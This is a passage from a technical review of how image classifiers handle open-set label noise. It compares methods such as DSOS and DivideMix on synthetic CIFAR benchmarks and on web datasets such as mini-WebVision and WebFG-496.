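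| Mixup | 66.71 | 59.54 | 42.87 |
| EvidentialMix | 65.11 | 55.65 | 28.51 |
| Jo-SRC | 67.37 | 61.70 | 37.95 |
| DSOS | 70.54 | 62.49 | 49.98 |

Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. DSOS, Albert and colleagues' own method, came first at every outlier rate. EvidentialMix beat plain training by 1.4 points with 20% outliers but trailed it by 17.5 points with 60%. It had been one of the two best methods on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the images replaced by outliers, also from ImageNet32.

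The extra mislabelled images and the smaller classes probably both contributed to the collapse. Albert and colleagues also ran EvidentialMix with the network and training settings they had chosen for DSOS, which may not have suited it.

The outliers' labels can matter even more than their source. On Feng and colleagues' CIFAR100-O at 40% noise, DivideMix gained 4.0 points over plain training with easy noise and lost 15.4 with hard noise. That difference is more than 19 points, whereas switching the outlier source between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32 changed DivideMix's accuracy by about 3 points in *EvidentialMix*. The other methods' gains also shrank with hard noise, from 16.1 to 4.2 points for SSR, from 11.3 to 4.3 for EvidentialMix and from 5.1 to 0.3 for DSOS, so SSR no longer led EvidentialMix.

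The multi-source comparisons above all use only easy noise. Nobody has yet tested whether the ranking by source holds for hard noise, such as wolves from CIFAR-100 or huskies from ImageNet32 labelled "dog", though that label would be correct for the huskies.

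## Do borrowed images resemble the outliers in real web data?

Borrowed images resemble web outliers only in part. Like borrowed images, most of the mislabeled images in web data that researchers have checked by hand belong to none of the known classes. But borrowed images usually have random labels, whereas web outliers are labeled with the search term that returned them. Robust methods still rank in roughly the same order on contaminated CIFAR sets as on web data, although the sizes of their gains differ widely.

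### A hand count of WebVision

WebVision contains 2.4 million images, which its creators collected from Google and Flickr by searching for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Many papers use a subset called mini-WebVision, the roughly 66,000 Google images for the first 50 classes. Albert and colleagues drew three random samples of 2,000 images from this subset. They first marked every image that didn't fit its label, then decided whether each marked image's true class was among the 50.

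| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 1,441 | 1,440 | 1,335 | 70.3% |
| Outliers | 460 | 429 | 573 | 24.4% |
| Mislabelled images of known classes | 98 | 130 | 91 | 5.3% |

Outliers make up about 82% of the noise. Their share of all images ranges from 21.5% in the second sample to 28.7% in the third, but random samples of this size should rarely differ by more than about three points. Perhaps the people checking the images judged borderline cases more strictly in the third sample.

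The split between outliers and mislabelled images also depends on mini-WebVision's short list of classes. *Supplementary material for Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data* (Albert, Ortego and colleagues, 2022) shows examples from 20 of these classes, all birds, salamanders or turtles. A picture of a dog labelled "robin" is an outlier in mini-WebVision but would be closed-set noise in the full set, which has dog classes. The full set may therefore have a smaller share of outliers.

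Few synthetic benchmarks use this mixture. In CIFAR80N-O, outliers make up at most 56% of the noise in the usual settings. The closest match is probably a setting in *EvidentialMix* with 22.5% outliers and 7.5% mislabelled images, where outliers make up three quarters of the noise.

### How a web outlier gets its label

Feng and colleagues illustrate web noise with WebVision images labelled "Tench", a freshwater fish. They mark some as clean, some as closed-set noise and some as open-set noise.

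Web outliers of the same kind also tend to share a label. Suppose a search for "coach", meant to find buses, returns 200 handbags, which all get the label "coach". If a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 0.1, their combined gradient for the "coach" score is 200 × (−0.9) = −180. With random labels, the gradients would cancel, as they do for house numbers in CIFAR-10. But because the handbags share a label, the network can learn early to classify handbags as coaches, and small-loss selection will then tend to keep them.

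This is closer to hard open-set noise than to easy noise, but a handbag looks nothing like a bus. CIFAR100-O leaves out this case, in which many similar outliers share the label of a class they don't resemble. Such outliers could do more harm than leopards labelled "cat", especially if one of the known classes is "backpack".

Other web outliers look somewhat like their class. In *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise*, Albert, Valmadre and colleagues (2024) compared web outliers with ImageNet32 images placed in CIFAR-100. They trained a network with SimCLR, which learns features from unlabelled images by matching altered versions of the same picture. They then trained a linear classifier to detect noisy images, using 45,000 images correctly labelled as noisy or clean, and tested it on another 5,000.

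The classifier separated the ImageNet32 images better than the web images. Albert and colleagues attribute this to web outliers being weakly related in meaning to the known classes, particularly through the text that led the search engine to return them. The classifier separated the web images better when it used features from earlier layers. A detector tested only on borrowed images may therefore look better than it would on web data.

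### The cost of web noise at a known rate

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark that adds wrongly labelled web images to clean datasets at chosen rates. Two of its datasets are MiniImageNet, with 50,000 training images of many kinds of objects, and Stanford Cars, with about 8,000 images of car models. In the paper that contains the WebVision survey, Albert and colleagues report these accuracies at the best epoch:

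| Dataset and method | No added noise (%) | 30% (%) | 50% (%) | 80% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet, plain training | 70.9 | 66.1 | 60.9 | 48.8 |
| MiniImageNet, bootstrapping | 71.8 | 66.6 | 62.6 | 50.1 |
| MiniImageNet, mixup | 72.8 | 66.8 | 63.2 | 50.7 |
| MiniImageNet, DSOS | 74.5 | 69.8 | 66.1 | 55.3 |
| Stanford Cars, plain training | 90.8 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 43.3 |
| Stanford Cars, dropout | 92.2 | 87.6 | 79.3 | 61.8 |
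| Stanford Cars, DSOS | 91.4 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 62.4 |

Bootstrapping, which mixes labels with predictions, gained less than 2 points over plain training on MiniImageNet. It also helped little in the experiments on borrowed images.

DSOS relabels mislabelled images and softens the labels of outliers. Most of its apparent 19-point gain on Stanford Cars at 80% noise probably has nothing to do with finding outliers, because dropout alone gains 18.5 points and, according to the supplement, DSOS used dropout on this dataset too.

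These losses again combine the harm done by wrong images with the loss of clean ones. The 2024 experiments separate the two by including a network trained only on the images known to be clean. At 20% web noise, this network reached 60.2% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for plain training on all the images. At 80% noise, the figures were 46.2% and 38.5%. The wrong images therefore lowered accuracy by 3.3 and 7.7 points. They include some mislabelled images of known classes, though outliers are the main kind of noise in web data.

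More accurate detection didn't bring accuracy closer to that limit. Albert and colleagues improved detection overall by combining the SimCLR features with noise estimates from an existing method called PLS. Yet when they trained only on the images judged clean, accuracy fell from 59.5% with PLS's own selection to 58.6% with the new one at 20% noise, and from 45.1% to 41.3% at 80% noise. The new detector mostly missed clean images of an object on a plain background, apparently because it grouped images by background colour. These simple images seem especially useful for training. Switching between the two detectors every epoch recovered them and improved on PLS's full training method.

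### From a split ImageNet to a web search

Wang and colleagues tested the same methods on contaminated CIFAR-10, their 200-class split of ImageNet, and images from a web search. The outliers in the ImageNet split are in the same format as the other images but have random labels.

To build the web set, they searched Google Images for terms from ImageNet and two other projects and kept every result. This gave about 1.2 million images, or roughly 800 per class, which implies about 1,500 classes. They had no clean test set for these classes, so they froze the trained network, replaced its last layer with one trained on CIFAR-100's correctly labelled images, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100's test set.

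In the web test, ResNet-50 reached 57.32% with plain training and 67.90% with iterative learning. The table shows each method's gain over plain training, in points:

| Method | CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 outliers, 40% | CIFAR-10 with ImageNet32 outliers, 40% | ImageNet split, 20% | Web search, unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | −7.0 | −6.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Bootstrapping | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
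| Forward | +1.3 | +8.1 | +5.7 | +4.3 |
| CNN-CRF | +1.7 | +8.9 | +8.0 | +6.6 |
| Iterative learning | +16.4 | +20.8 | +11.8 | +10.6 |

The top three methods rank in the same order in every column, but Forward and CNN-CRF help much more on web images than the CIFAR-100 column suggests. Both methods assume that every image belongs to a known class, and with about 1,500 classes that assumption will hold for many of the mislabeled images. On this evidence, the ImageNet32 outliers, which may include real dogs and trucks, are a better stand-in for a broad web search than the CIFAR-100 outliers.

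The web test measures only the quality of the features. Replacing the last layer removes any damage that the wrong labels did to it, so the test may understate the harm to a classifier in ordinary use.

### Do rankings on CIFAR carry over?

Sun and colleagues list scores for 16 methods, including plain training, on both CIFAR80N-O and WebFG-496. WebFG-496 contains 53,339 training images from the web, divided into Web-Aircraft, Web-Bird and Web-Car, which cover aircraft types, bird species and car models. The CIFAR80N-O tests use a seven-layer network, while the WebFG-496 tests use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

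One can compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the mildest setting of CIFAR80N-O (symmetric 20%) and the average of the three web sets, Σd² is 140 and ρ is 0.79. The other three settings give 0.82 to 0.87. So a method that does well on CIFAR80N-O usually does well on these web images, though there are exceptions. UNICON ranks thirteenth in the mildest CIFAR setting and fifth on the web images.

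But the outliers may have little to do with this agreement. Sun and colleagues tested the same methods on CIFAR100N-C, which uses all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and has only closed-set noise. Its rank correlations with the web results are 0.80 to 0.88, as high as those of CIFAR80N-O. Adding 20 outlier classes therefore didn't make the benchmark better at predicting how methods rank on web data. The agreement may instead arise because later methods are better trained in general, and because researchers tend to publish methods that do well on all the usual benchmarks.

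The sizes of the gains don't carry over. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR80N-O, WebFG-496 and Food101N, a set of about 310,000 web images of 101 kinds of food with roughly 80% correct labels:

| Method | CIFAR80N-O, symmetric 20% (%) | WebFG-496, average (%) | Food101N (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 29.37 | 61.93 | 84.51 |
| Jo-SRC | 65.83 | 84.03 | 86.66 |
| PNP | 67.00 | 85.86 | 87.50 |
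| Zhao and colleagues | 67.32 | 86.10 | 88.73 |

The order is the same on all three, but the best method gains 38 points on CIFAR80N-O and only 4 on Food101N. Food101N has about 3,000 images per class, compared with roughly 90 to 135 in the three WebFG sets, so plain training still has plenty of correct examples. The networks for both web datasets were also pretrained on ImageNet, while the CIFAR network was not.

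On mini-WebVision, even the choice of test set can change how methods rank. ELR, a method that discourages memorisation, had higher accuracy than mixup on WebVision's own validation images (76.26% against 75.44%) but lower accuracy on ImageNet's validation images (68.71% against 71.44%). Mixup also beat ELR on CIFAR-100 with 20% ImageNet32 outliers and 20% mislabelled images. In 2026 Sun and colleagues reported that their method, Jo-SNC, reached 82.32% on the WebVision test set and 80.16% on the ImageNet one, compared with 76.32% and 74.42% for DivideMix on the same type of network.

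DivideMix's results also suggest that the hard noise simulated in CIFAR100-O doesn't closely match web noise. At a 40% noise rate on CIFAR100-O, DivideMix fell 15 points below plain training, but on WebFG-496 it averaged 80.38%, more than 18 points above plain training. It did least well on Web-Bird, where it scored 74.40% against Co-teaching's 76.68%. The web sets probably contain a mixture of hard outliers, easily recognised ones and mislabelled images that DivideMix can correct. Pretraining may also have helped it.

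### Web datasets with other kinds of noise

How people collect a dataset affects its mix of noise. Clothing1M comes entirely from a database of clothes, so many of its mislabeled images show a garment from another class in the dataset, which makes them closed-set noise. When Albert and colleagues combined two networks for each method, DSOS beat DivideMix on mini-WebVision by 78.76% to 77.32%, but DivideMix beat DSOS on Clothing1M by 74.76% to 74.13%. These results are consistent with the idea that softening the labels of outliers helps most where outliers are common, though the second gap is small.

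Animal-10N, by contrast, contains five pairs of animals that people easily confuse. Fifteen participants sorted its web images into the ten classes, and about 8% of the labels are wrong, probably in most cases because a participant chose the wrong animal of a pair.

When the labels in a face recognition dataset are people's names, an outlier is a photograph of someone who isn't on the list. Nearly every outlier is still a face and shares most of its features with the known classes. House numbers added to CIFAR-10 are therefore a poor model of these outliers, and even a wolf and a dog may look less alike than two strangers.

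### What unlabelled noise leaves unknown

Most web datasets have no record of which labels are wrong. Zhao and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in WebFG-496 at over 25% but note that the dataset has no information for verifying the labels.

Researchers can measure a method's final accuracy on these sets, but not how many outliers it found or how many good images it threw away. They also can't train on the clean images alone to see how much harm the wrong ones do. When Jo-SNC scores 25 points higher than plain training on WebFG-496, they can't tell how much of the gain comes from handling outliers, correcting labels or better training in general. Jo-SNC also gained 6.8 points on Animal-10N, from 79.40% to 86.17%, even though only about 8% of the labels there are wrong, so better training in general probably accounts for part of that gain.

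Researchers often return to synthetic noise to test the separate parts of a method. On CIFAR80N-O, accuracy fell from 67.32% to 64.75% when Zhao and colleagues removed their check for outliers. The same experiment on Web-Bird could show whether the check raises accuracy there, but not whether the images it removes are really outliers.

Hand-labelled images can fill some of these gaps. Feng and colleagues argue for testing OOD detection as well as accuracy, and introduced an open-set test set for WebVision. Researchers can use it to check whether a network trained on web images detects unfamiliar ones. It doesn't identify the outliers in the training set, but the public annotations from the WebVision survey do so for a small part of mini-WebVision. They cover nearly 6,000 training images, including about 1,460 outliers and 320 mislabelled images. A method that trains on mini-WebVision already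 gives each of these images a score or a category, so comparing its decisions with the annotations would measure how well it detects real web outliers. Researchers could also count how many of the outliers resemble the class on their label, which the survey didn't record.
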